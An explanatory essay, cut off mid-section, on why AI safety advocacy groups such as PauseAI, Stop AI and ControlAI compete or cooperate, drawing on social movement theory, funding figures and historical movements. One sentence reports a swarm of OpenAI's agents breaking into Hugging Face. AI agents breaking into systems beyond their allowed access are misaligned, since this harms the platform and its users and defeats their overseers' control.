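# How competing AI safety advocacy groups agree on shared standards and joint action

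## The groups, what they want, and what coordination means

AI safety advocacy is organised work to make governments and companies develop artificial intelligence without causing serious harm. Most of the people who do it belong to advocacy organisations, which are formal groups that try to change policy, company behaviour or public opinion. Sociologists call them social movement organisations. Several of the best known were founded in 2023 or later. Some worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Others campaign on harms that people already suffer at work, in school or near data centres.

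The groups do not follow a common plan. A staff member at CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, has complained that the movement is "highly uncoordinated", with everyone pushing their own idea, and suggested that the others unite behind the policy CeSIA itself favours. An American who had spent time bringing advocates together replied that talking achieves only so much. The organisations have different funders, principles and interests, and learning about another group's project does not make a group drop its own.

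### Who the groups are

The protest groups are the most visible. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, and it is now a federation of campaign groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of a Guardian report from October 2026. PauseAI demands a pause in the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. Its volunteers hold lawful demonstrations and lobby legislators. The central body is a registered Dutch charity funded by donations. Its leaders put total spending since 2023 at under $600,000. In mid-2026 they warned that the money would run out in October, but a new gift was later expected to fund about two more months.

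PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name and its demand for a treaty, but it is a separate legal entity with its own director, Holly Elmore. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, an appeal for readers' support, Elmore wrote that the group cannot draw on many of the usual charitable funds because it is a political organisation. Small gifts and occasional grants both matter to it.

Two activists who had met through PauseAI started Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. The group demands a permanent, international ban on AI development, and its members have blockaded company offices. One member, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail for seven days in August 2026 for helping to chain the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. She told reporters in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail* that the group had by then begun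 to shift its attention from company executives to San Francisco's City Hall.

Pull the Plug, a British group that started campaigning in January 2026, has about 300 members. It wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts, and to carry out what the assemblies decide. The group says on its *About Us* page that it is not anti-AI. Its members interrupt industry dinners and conferences. Its money comes from memberships, foundations and individuals, and its organisers told the Guardian that one backer, whom they would not name, works in the AI industry.

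Public campaigns try to reach voters and legislators without building a protest movement. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, buys advertising and talks to politicians, and it once flew a blimp over an international AI summit. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, its best-known success was persuading British members of parliament and peers to sign a statement on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. PauseAI's leaders estimate that ControlAI's budget is about ten times their own. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that gave PauseAI its central idea, a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems. The institute also makes grants, some to other campaigners. In May 2026 it recommended a grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US, according to its *PauseAI US* (2026).

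Expert and policy groups rely on the reputations of the people who sign their statements. The Center for AI Safety, in the United States, organised the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it. CeSIA's main campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which it launched in September 2025 with The Future Society, a policy organisation, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A red line is a limit that no developer or government may cross. The call asked governments to reach an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026. According to the OECD, more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people signed it.

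Much of the money for this kind of work comes from philanthropists close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as the field's main funder and discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's own main funder. CeSIA has also asked donors on Manifund, a fundraising site, to support its efforts to turn its call into binding agreements.

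These kinds of group overlap. Irreplaceable, a campaign that launched in August 2026, recruited paid organisers for walkouts at more than 100 American colleges and wants AI paused and under public control. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article that also notes that Irreplaceable names no donors.

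Other organisations existed long before anyone campaigned on AI and took up the issue because it affects the people they represent or serve. Hollywood writers went on strike over AI clauses in their contracts. Child-safety and consumer groups press for laws on the products that reach families. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI and human dignity. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that used to defend green belts, now fights data centres, and its director says its supporter list has grown from 400 to 4,000. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes a public database of such efforts around the world, including lawsuits and worker organising. These organisations usually ask for protection from a particular employer, product or building site. They fund this work much as they fund everything else, from dues, collections and their own donors,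 so they have less reason than the newer groups to fight over AI safety money.

### Harms, policies and tactics

Which harm matters most is only one of the things on which these groups differ, and it settles less than one might expect. Accounts of their quarrels still tend to describe a single divide, between those who fear extinction and those who care about present harms. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI is on the march*, a report for the research group Social Change Lab, found the movement small, concentrated in the Global North and split in this way. The split was visible when the British government held its AI Safety Summit in 2023, with the dangers of the most advanced models high on the agenda. A group of the civil-society participants signed a statement, as did the AI Now Institute, asking for regulation of harms already well established, such as software that sets workers'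 pay or decides who gets benefits. Some in that camp go further and argue that talk of extinction distracts from companies' present conduct.

The policies that groups want range from regulation, which lets development continue under rules, to a pause until some condition is met, to a ban. People's fears don't determine which of these they want, so even people with quite different fears can agree. In September 2026 the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, appeared at the same conference in Washington to demand strong restrictions on AI. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and China cut off from American AI technology. Their proposals on China conflict, because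 a treaty needs Beijing's agreement and Bannon wants to shut China out as an enemy.

A call for a "pause" or "ban" also has to specify what would be paused or banned. Stop AI wants to end AI development permanently. Stop the AI Race, a protest campaign founded by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, asked in November 2026 for a treaty between the United States and China that would prohibit superintelligence. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* reported the demand from a rally of about 150 people in San Francisco. Both groups want a ban, but the treaty would not affect ordinary AI products.

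Groups can also disagree about tactics, even when they agree on nearly everything else. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, calls direct action "extremely counterproductive". He argues that it provokes something like an immune response in the wider public and lets AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. Stop AI's members are willing to be arrested to get attention, while ControlAI does not demonstrate at all. A hunger strike outside an office breaks no rule against blockades, but most advocates still will not go that far. For *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) met a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic in December 2026, and noted that few advocates are open to drastic measures despite how urgent they say the danger is.

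Supporting a demand does not mean supporting the tactic used to press it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about advanced AI for years, testified in Kaufmyn's defence, but IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* cautions that researchers who sympathise with her position do not necessarily approve of the blockade.

Distinguishing the three explains some otherwise odd pairings. PauseAI and Stop AI share a fear and want policies that go in the same general direction, yet PauseAI US says that it has never worked with Stop AI. PauseAI and Pull the Plug prioritize different harms and want different policies, but in February 2026 they led a march together past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates the crowd at 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Although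 Pull the Plug uses direct action, the march involved nothing that either group objected to.

### A scale of coordination

"Coordination" covers arrangements that cost very different amounts. It helps to set them out by how much freedom each group gives up.

| Step | What the groups do | What each gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Tell one another their plans, contacts and findings | Some secrecy |
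| Avoiding duplication | Divide up tasks or places, often through an informal domain agreement | The freedom to work on anything, anywhere |
| Joint statement | Publicly endorse one text or demand, a common position | Its own wording, and its distance from the other signatories |
| Joint campaign | Pool people or money, for one event (an event coalition) or for longer | Staff time, money and part of the credit |
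| Common rules | Adopt a shared standard, either as a demand on AI companies or as a limit on their own conduct | The freedom to do otherwise when it would pay |
| Merger | Become one organisation | Its name, its leadership and its separate existence |

In a coalition such as the Pro-Human AI Coalition, organisations pool resources for a shared goal but, unlike in a merger, each keeps its own identity and leadership.

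AI groups already do a fair amount of the coordination near the top of the table. PauseAI's leaders say that they leave the drafting of policy mostly to organisations such as ControlAI, and in Germany the two work closely together on outreach to legislators. The red lines call was a large joint statement, for which CeSIA gathered dozens of organisations. CeSIA's complaint is still consistent with this, because signing takes an afternoon and each signatory then goes back to its own campaign. The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* claims that almost no major AI safety organisation has worked on coalition-building, with PauseAI for a long time the only exception its author knew of. That claim would be wrong about joint statements, but it is much more accurate about long campaigns with pooled staff and money.

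Common rules are easier to find within organisations than between them. PauseAI's national chapters must accept a code of conduct and a set of public positions, and the central organisation can stop a chapter from using the name if it departs from them. No independent group has comparable power over another. PauseAI's leaders say they might merge with another group if their own fundraising were depriving better work of money.

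Groups do not have to take these steps in order. Two organisations that could never sign the same text can still agree not to hold rallies on the same day, while others will sign a joint text without sharing any information with each other.

The kind of coordination a group wants depends largely on what it has to protect. A group that relies on access to legislators risks little by exchanging notes privately, but a lot by sharing a stage with people who shout at executives. The reverse may be true for a protest group, because what it offers is turnout. A group with a single clear demand may fear that allies will dilute it. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in the AI industry, told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would leave safety advocates "overwhelmed" by passionate people who misunderstand the problem.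 Felix de Simone of PauseAI US takes nearly the opposite view and says anyone may join, whatever worries them about AI, as long as they support the group's proposed solutions.

Groups that work together risk being blamed for each other's conduct. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, and that the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. If a few dozen chat messages can link a group to a crime, its leaders have reason to be careful about which groups they appear with in public. Opponents also look for signs of cooperation. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a partisan article, presents funding ties and friendships among safety groups as proof of a premeditated campaign. Whether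 or not that accusation is fair, the risk of facing it gives groups a reason to coordinate openly or not at all.

### The same aims and the same supporters

Groups with similar aims can gain a lot by acting together. A legislator can dismiss one small organisation more easily than twenty making the same request. Fournes told the London marchers that when people with such different concerns all say "slow down", perhaps it is time to listen. A treaty would also benefit every group that wanted it, including those that did little to win it.

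But the groups compete for the volunteers and money needed to win it, because a volunteer's free Saturday usually goes to one group and a donation has one recipient. Rogers and colleagues put civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1% of global AI funding. Elmore made her appeal while readers of the Effective Altruism Forum were voting on where to send donations, and she had to argue that PauseAI US needed the money more than an animal welfare fund did. Groups sometimes fund each other, as the Future of Life Institute did with its grant to PauseAI US, but the grant also leaves PauseAI US partly dependent on an organisation with its own campaigns.

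The pool of supporters can grow, and in 2026 it grew fast. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and 681 people signed up in one week. The same two events alarmed Emma, a 28-year-old London bartender, who joined Pull the Plug although she had never taken direct action before.

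## Finding the cause of rivalry: money, members and recognition

Zald and McCarthy (1979) argued that similar goals are themselves a source of rivalry in social movements, because organisations that share them appeal to the same sympathisers and the same foundations. Their working paper, *Social Movement Industries*, became a book chapter in 1980. Sociologists had usually studied one organisation at a time and assumed that groups with similar goals would help one another. One might similarly expect the influx of new volunteers in 2026 to have left campaigners with less to quarrel over.

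### A theory borrowed from economics

Zald and McCarthy call all the organisations that pursue similar goals an industry, just as economists do with firms that sell similar products. Like a firm, an advocacy organisation has to pay for wages, travel and offices. It normally can't force anyone to contribute, so it has to persuade people to. It also competes for what they call symbolic dominance, meaning that sympathisers accept its programme, tactics and leaders as the best ones for the cause.

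Zald and McCarthy's first hypothesis is that groups with similar goals compete harder, and quarrel more openly, when sympathisers have less money to spare. The amount depends on the state of the economy, the number of sympathisers and how many of them the groups reach. Their example is a dispute that was going on as they wrote. The NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, had a legal arm called the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. Under pressure from the tax authorities, the fund became a separate body in 1957 so that gifts to it would stay tax-deductible. Few people noticed, and for 22 years donors often took the two for one group, so money meant for one went to the other. By 1979 the NAACP wanted to stop the fund from using its initials in appeals. Zald and McCarthy point out that the argument had become more strident just as money for civil rights groups was shrinking.

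The timing fits the hypothesis, but one quarrel can't establish it. The two organisations had the same initials and had been receiving each other's cheques for two decades, which might have led to a fight whatever the state of the economy. The paper also has a case from better economic times, which allows a rough comparison. In the early 1970s the American Civil Liberties Union, until then devoted to free-speech litigation, began to campaign against the Vietnam War and for abortion rights. It gained tens of thousands of members through mass mailings and now competed for the same donors as women's and anti-war organisations. Little open conflict followed, and spare money was growing at the time. The two cases differ in the way the hypothesis predicts, but they also differ in many other ways, and the authors chose both.

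### Members who can belong to several groups

A donor can split a gift between two groups, but whether a member can belong to both depends on the groups. Inclusive organisations ask little of most members and let them join other groups, while exclusive ones demand heavy commitment and discourage other memberships. Zald and McCarthy expect inclusive groups to compete less fiercely, because a person can join one without leaving another. They expect the worst fights between exclusive groups that recruit from a small pool, because each member takes a long time to persuade and train. Their example is the conflict between Elijah Muhammad's Black Muslims and the Organization of Afro-American Unity, which Malcolm X founded after he broke with them. The new group took several members with it, and the conflict turned murderous.

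Zald and McCarthy have some survey data for the inclusive half of this claim. About 30% of the members of Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, also belonged to the League of Women Voters. This shows that belonging to both was common, but not that shared members make the two groups gentler with each other. For the exclusive half, they have vivid cases and one systematic study. The sociologist William Gamson compared 53 groups and found that exclusive organisations did not split more than others. People had come to believe they did because small left-wing parties split so often in the 1930s. Zald and McCarthy suspect that the belief comes from what happens after a split. When Friends of the Earth broke away from the Sierra Club after a series of lost arguments about tactics, for example, the Sierra Club lent the new group its mailing list.

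Most AI groups, including PauseAI US, are inclusive in this sense. Stop AI is closer to exclusive because it asks people to risk jail, and PauseAI's ban on civil disobedience makes it awkward to be active in both groups. If the hypothesis is right, Stop AI and PauseAI should compete harder for an experienced activist than PauseAI and ControlAI would for an email subscriber.

### When funders and governments choose

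Foundations, churches and government agencies give larger sums than individuals do, and there are fewer of them. When a handful of institutions control most of the money, a grant to one group looks like a grant refused to another. Zald and McCarthy cite Ronald Lawson's study of tenants' organisations in New York City. As institutional money for tenants' work increased, more organisations appeared and they competed harder for it. Zald and McCarthy add that groups that cannot get such money attack the legitimacy of those that can. They therefore hypothesise that institutional funding increases conflict between inclusive groups when people know who receives it, but they were unsure whether this holds for exclusive groups.

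This doesn't quite fit the first hypothesis, because the tenants' groups fought harder while their money was growing. Both can be true if the source of the money matters as well as the amount. The Civil Liberties Union's new income came from thousands of people who each decided independently to give, so no rival could see a particular donation as money taken from it. But the evidence from the tenants' groups covers only one movement in one city.

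Funders can also choose how they award grants. Zald and McCarthy expect conflict if a foundation picks one proposal from many, and cooperation if it offers grants to coalitions. The Ford Foundation took the second approach when it paid for the Southwest Council of La Raza, which was to fund and direct local boards drawn from existing Mexican-American organisations. This shows that a funder can create an alliance, but the paper has no comparison to show whether the members would otherwise have been in conflict.

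Governments hand out recognition, which can be as valuable as money. Officials prefer to deal with organisations that ask for less change. When they treat some groups as legitimate spokesmen and ignore others, the ignored groups accuse the favoured ones of selling out. The favoured groups may gain further standing by hitting back or by keeping a dignified silence. One hypothesis is that conflict between groups with similar audiences becomes more bitter as they differ more in how much change they want and which tactics they think it needs. The evidence is historical and comes from the battles between communist and non-communist trade unions in the 1940s and 1950s and from an account of the civil rights movement. Unions are an extreme case because a union that loses the contest for recognition cannot bargain for the workers at all and has to leave.

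The examples can't settle this last hypothesis, because groups with very different aims also disagree with each other. Communist and non-communist trade unionists would have had plenty to argue about even if no employer or government had ever chosen between them.

### Later tests

Researchers have since tested the basic idea of competition much more thoroughly than the hypotheses about quarrels. Ingram and Yue (2008) reviewed this work in *Structure, Affect and Identity as Bases of Organizational Competition and Cooperation*. The most relevant study, by the sociologist Miller McPherson in 1983, measured how much voluntary associations sought the same kinds of members. The more two associations overlapped, the more each held back the other's growth. Dozens of other studies count the organisations in a field and find that crowding leads to fewer new organisations and more failures. The pattern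 holds for craft and industrial unions and two kinds of Israeli farming community.

These results all concern growth and survival. An association can lose members to another for years without the two quarrelling, so the results support the premise of Zald and McCarthy's theory but provide little evidence for or against their claims about open conflict.

Ingram and Yue also object that organisations that depend on the same resource share an interest in making it grow, so the overlap can produce either rivalry or cooperation. Hotel managers in Sydney, for example, competed for the same guests, but those who were friends sent customers to one another when their own hotels were full. Ingram and Yue think the outcome depends largely on whether the people involved see one another as competitors or as members of one group. This is encouraging for anyone trying to bring advocates together, because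 perceptions are easier to change than the supply of donors.

The closest study of how money affects joint protest comes from the aid industry. In *The NGO Scramble*, Cooley and Ron (2002) argued that as more aid organisations enter a field and donors make them bid for short, renewable contracts, decent people start to behave like anxious contractors. In their main case, more than 200 relief organisations went to Goma, in what was then Zaire, after 1.5 million Rwandans fled to Zaire and Tanzania in 1994. The refugees included armed men who had carried out the genocide of the Tutsi. These men recruited and trained in the camps and sold relief goods.

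Ron interviewed staff of a large Western charity, called "Refugee Help" in the article. Many of them saw the problem. The charity might have organised a coalition that threatened to suspend food deliveries until somebody removed the militias. But at the height of the crisis its work in Goma was paying 13% of its headquarters costs, and it could not be sure that others would join. During a security scare in one camp, another relief group made it known that it would take over Refugee Help's contract at once if deliveries stopped even briefly. No coalition formed, though the Belgian branch of Médecins Sans Frontières did protest by refusing to bid for new contracts in Goma and campaigning instead.

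Two other cases support the same conclusion. In Kyrgyzstan, contractors for three donors each drafted a separate pension reform, although an official on one of the projects admitted that pooling the work would have been better. In Bosnia, United Nations soldiers and European monitors began inspecting prisoner-of-war camps, which was the Red Cross's job, and local commanders played the three organisations off against one another. Hardly any money was directly at stake in Bosnia, but the newcomers wanted to be seen protecting prisoners because their future support depended on looking useful.

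Cooley and Ron acknowledge that three cases are not a definitive test. Refugee Help's staff also gave other reasons for their silence, including the frantic pace of work and fear of a violent reaction from the militias. Advocacy also differs from relief work because no rival can take over a group's protest the next morning under the same contract. The pressure of short-term funding applies to both, however. An organisation with a few months' money left has to think about its next grant first, although fear for survival sometimes drives groups into a coalition instead.

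### Who pays for AI safety

The money behind AI safety is growing fast and comes from very few places. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists eleven funders. The five largest, going by what they expect to give in 2026, are these:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
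| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the listed money in 2025 and is due to supply about 56% in 2026. The field is becoming somewhat less dependent on one donor, but the three largest funders account for about nine tenths of the total in both years. The figures are rough. Many are the compiler's best guesses, the one for Longview is based on the assumption that the second half of 2026 will match the first, and a grant that passes from one funder through another may appear twice. They also cover the whole field, including technical research and training, so they don't show how much any campaign group can hope to receive.

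The first of Zald and McCarthy's hypotheses implies that a threefold increase in funding should reduce rivalry, but PauseAI was running short of money in the same year. A protest group benefits only from funding it can get. Many charitable funds are closed to PauseAI US because of its political work. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is unlikely to fund protesters who chain the company's doors shut. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more promising because its backer, Jaan Tallinn, favours restrictions on AI and it spreads its money widely. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports about $34 million for 89 organisations, an average of roughly $380,000, with 86% going to AI.

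Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) argues that the number of funders matters less than whether another could step in if the main one withdrew, and Lewars says that often none could. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He asks readers to discount his argument because his advisory business and fund could gain from a wider spread of grant-makers. His account of the meetings is still useful, because a group that plans with one funder in mind has less attention left for what other groups are planning.

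Zald and McCarthy would expect a dominant funder to encourage both rivalry and cooperation. Applicants feel that only one of them can win, but the funder can also insist that they work together. With several large funders, a group that one of them turned down could try another, so a rival's success would hurt less. Lewars concedes, however, that the more funders there are who can act alone, the more likely it is that one will back a harmful project that all the others refused.

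He also expects a windfall, potentially more than $37 billion, as people who have grown rich from AI start to give their money away. Some campaigners would feel unable to accept it. If New York's tenants' groups are any guide, they will then question the independence of the groups that do, and their criticism will sound principled whether or not it is partly motivated by envy.

Competition for grants also affects how groups describe themselves. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that as far as they can tell "only one organisation is building this infrastructure across continents". They describe policy organisations such as ControlAI as partners with a different role. The claim may well be true, but it would help PauseAI compete for grants even if it were only partly true, because donors in this field like to fund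 work that would not happen without them. Once a group has told donors that nobody else does its work, it will find it harder to report doing that work jointly.

The comments under the appeal suggest a problem similar to the NAACP's. da Rui and Fournes state near the top that their group is not PauseAI US. One reader replied that such disclaimers would not help, because anything good either group did would reflect well on the other, and that only a change of name could separate them. Another had considered giving to PauseAI US because it is a registered American charity and his money was in an account that favours such charities. A fundraiser for PauseAI US then offered, in the same thread, to talk to him. Tax status and a shared name also caused the confusion in 1979. These comments are only a few individual reactions, and they don't show how much money, if any, has gone to the wrong group.

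Recognition is harder to measure. Officials decide which AI safety groups to invite, but no government certifies one as the official voice of AI safety, the way a labour board certifies a union. PauseAI's leaders worry that if people come to see it as a band of rebels, it will lose credibility with the politicians it needs, so they stress that its protests are orderly and propose a solution. This worry gives them a reason to keep their distance from rougher groups, beyond any disapproval of what those groups do.

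The American who tried to bring advocates together blamed their different funders, principles and interests. The remedy depends on how much each contributes to the trouble, but this is one person's account and doesn't show that.

### A campaign that neither group will join

Two groups that agree completely can still refuse to work together. Suppose a bill to regulate AI has a 20% chance of passing, and a joint campaign by two groups would raise that to 30%. If each group values the bill's passage at 10 units, the increase of 10 percentage points is worth 1 unit to each.

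Each group would have to spend 0.3 in staff time and money. It would also lose 0.9 in future grants, because funders can't see who did the work behind a joint success and prefer to fund work with one group's name on it. If someone keeps a record of who did what, and the funders trust it, that loss falls to 0.2.

| For each group | Credit unclear | Credit recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the bill's better chance | +1.0 | +1.0 |
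| Staff time and money spent | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Future grants lost | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Net result | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Recording credit moves both groups from staying out to joining, even though the bill and their opinions of it stay the same. A group is better off joining whenever the gain exceeds its spending and lost grants combined, so here each group will join if it loses less than 0.7 in grants. Persuading the groups to care more about the bill would also work, but they would have to value it at more than 12 units. In line with Zald and McCarthy's point about coalition grants, a funder could get the same result by offering each group a grant of 0.3 on condition that they campaign together, changing each group's net gain from −0.2 to +0.1.

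If the funders give the lost 0.9 to a third group that is just as good, the two groups that did the work would be poorer, but the cause as a whole would lose nothing. Leaving out that lost funding, the campaign would bring the two groups benefits of 2 for an outlay of 0.6, yet they still choose not to run it.

Recording credit will not save every campaign, because groups can still free-ride even when the records are perfect. The example assumes that nothing happens unless both groups take part. If one group could instead raise the chance of success to 25% by itself, the other would gain 0.5 without taking part. It would also end up with 0.5 if it joined, after subtracting its costs and the 0.2 it would lose in grants, so it would have no particular reason to join.

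Real groups could not fill in these numbers with any confidence. The exercise is mainly useful for finding which line of the table is the problem. If it is the third, even a well-argued appeal for unity will not help, and the groups would do better to talk to the funder.

### Telling competition from disagreement

Groups that refuse to cooperate because of money seldom say so. They are more comfortable citing a principle, and they may well believe it. One way to find out whether money is the reason is to ask each group separately what it would do about a particular proposal if its funding were guaranteed. A concrete question, such as "Would you sign this letter alongside these other groups if your budget for the next three years were guaranteed no matter who got the credit?", is much harder to dodge than a general one about willingness to collaborate.

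If both groups would sign a joint agreement once their income was guaranteed, their quarrel is about resources, and shared credit or a coalition grant may settle it. If one would still refuse, they have a disagreement that money won't resolve. For example, a guaranteed income would be unlikely to persuade PauseAI to help Stop AI hold a blockade. If two policy groups refused to back each other's nearly identical bills, competition for resources would be a more likely cause.

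People can answer a hypothetical question however they like, so it helps to compare their answer with what they do. Money may be driving the quarrel if it began or got worse when funds ran short, as it did at the NAACP, or if the group works happily with others that hold the same objectionable views but appeal to different donors. The Belgian doctors in Goma gave up the income and then protested, which is unusually strong evidence of conviction. Refugee Help is a more typical case, and Cooley and Ron can only argue that it might have spoken out if fewer rivals had been waiting for its contracts. A funder with enough money can make the guarantee real by paying next year's grants in advance and watching what the groups do.

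The test needs to be broader when the resource at stake isn't money. A protest group may be more afraid of losing its best organisers, and a policy group of losing its invitations to the ministry. The test can also ask whether a group would still refuse if it kept all its members and its access to officials. PauseAI and PauseAI US could each be well funded and still worry about being blamed for what the other does.

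Money can also shape what a group believes, and the test will not detect this. Lewars observes that smaller organisations usually follow the dominant funder's judgement of which problems and groups deserve attention. A group that has spent ten years choosing projects and hiring staff with one funder's approval in mind may now sincerely hold that funder's views, and would then give the same answer even if its money were guaranteed.

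## Splits and boycotts over aims, tactics and allies

Some quarrels would continue even if every group had a guaranteed income, because they aren't about money. Many never lead to a split. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, distinguish infighting from factions, schisms and defections. They write that it typically starts in small planning meetings, where activists are working out how open a group can be and still stand for something. Kretschmer uses "schism" only for a formal break, such as when members leave because they cannot resolve a conflict within the group. A group boycotts another when it refuses to attend events, sign statements, share a platform or be listed with it. A schism need not lead to a boycott. Friends of the Earth, for example, left the Sierra Club but could still use its mailing list.

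### The problem, the remedy and the presentation

In *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), the sociologist Robert Benford sorted the American movement's internal quarrels by subject. A frame is how people interpret a situation, including what is wrong, who is responsible and what would help. Benford had taken part in the movement during the 1980s, mainly in Texas, and he worked from field notes, interviews and the groups' own documents.

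He found three kinds of dispute. In what he called diagnostic disputes, activists disagreed about the problem and who had caused it. Some blamed the weapons, while others blamed governments, the arms industry or a moral failing in society. Prognostic disputes were about the remedy. The movement's most popular demand was a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Pacifists who wanted the United States to disarm regardless of what the Soviet Union did thought this far too modest. Frame resonance disputes were about how to persuade people who had not made up their minds. For example, a talk about what a bomb would do to the listeners' own city might rouse them or leave them numb.

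AI groups have all three kinds of dispute. They disagree about which harm matters most, which is a diagnostic dispute, and about whether to seek a pause or a ban, which is a dispute over the remedy. Blockades are harder to classify because they raise two kinds of dispute. When PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about blockades, they disagree about the remedy, since a remedy includes the means of getting it. But when Fournes says that blockades turn the public against the movement, he is talking about presentation.

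Benford found frame disputes throughout the movement. He concluded that they used up energy and goodwill but also helped the movement by pushing groups into different kinds of work. He studied only one movement, mostly from inside one part of it, so his evidence is a weak guide to how often each kind of dispute leads to a break. Four years later, Benford (1997) was still calling for systematic empirical studies of how movements frame their causes. The typology also has no obvious place for a quarrel over allies, which did much to break up the American women's suffrage movement.

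### Women's suffrage, 1869 to 1890

In 1866, abolitionists and women's rights campaigners founded the American Equal Rights Association to win the vote for all adults, regardless of race or sex. Early in 1869, Congress sent the states the Fifteenth Amendment, which would bar them from denying the vote because of race, but not because of sex. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed it. Lucy Stone supported it, though she regretted that it left women out.

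They had already fallen out over an ally. During a campaign in Kansas in 1867, Stanton and Anthony had accepted help from George Francis Train, a rich Democrat who argued for women's votes by insulting Black men. He then helped pay for their newspaper, and Stanton wrote similar insults. At the association's meeting in New York in May 1869, the abolitionist Stephen Foster demanded that the two women give up their positions. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the country's leading Black campaigner, argued that Black men needed the vote more urgently because mobs were killing them. When someone asked whether this was also true of Black women, he replied that it was, but because they were Black, not because they were women.

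Days later, Stanton and Anthony founded the National Woman Suffrage Association. Stone's circle complained that nobody had told them about it, and in November they founded the American Woman Suffrage Association. The National wanted a federal amendment and also campaigned on divorce and women's work. The American campaigned only for the vote, mostly state by state, and let men serve as officers.

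After the states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment in 1870, the two sides had nothing left to decide about it, but they stayed apart for another twenty years. Theodore Tilton, an editor, tried to arrange a merger in 1870, but Stone's side turned it down. When Stanton and Anthony began to compile a history of the movement, Stone refused to supply an account of her life, which left her rivals to tell much of her story. Stanton's daughter eventually wrote the chapter on the American association.

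The American association reopened contact in 1887 by voting for talks, and Stone met Anthony in Boston that December. Two younger women did much of the negotiating: Alice Stone Blackwell, Stone's daughter, and Rachel Foster, an ally of Anthony's. By then the National had narrowed its programme and both associations were working in the states. The Senate had voted down a federal suffrage amendment by 34 to 16 in January 1887, so neither could claim its own strategy was succeeding. They merged in February 1890, with Stanton as president. Matilda Joslyn Gage, a leader of the National who thought Anthony had forced the merger through, left to start her own group.

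For twenty years the movement had paid for two sets of conventions and speakers, but it is hard to show that this delayed the vote. Four states had full women's suffrage by 1896, and no other state adopted it until 1910, even though the movement was united throughout those years. The historian Ellen DuBois argued in *Feminism and Suffrage* (1978) that the 1869 split did some good because it freed women to build a movement independent of the abolitionists and the Republican Party. The harm to the alliance with Black campaigners is clearer. The merged association later courted white southerners who wanted to keep Black people from voting.

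### Japan's movement against the bomb

The Japanese movement divided over whose nuclear tests to condemn. It had grown out of public anger at an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll in 1954. Its national body, the Japan Council against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs, or Gensuikyo, held a world conference every August from 1955. Mayors and women's groups came out to meet supporters who walked the 1,000 kilometres from Hiroshima to Tokyo in 1958. Conservatives and moderate socialists left after 1960 in a dispute over Japan's security treaty with the United States, as Shimotaka recounts in *Nihon Hidankyo’s path to Nobel Peace Prize, Part 3*. The main groups left in Gensuikyo were the Communist Party and the Socialist Party, which had the backing of Sohyo, a large trade union federation.

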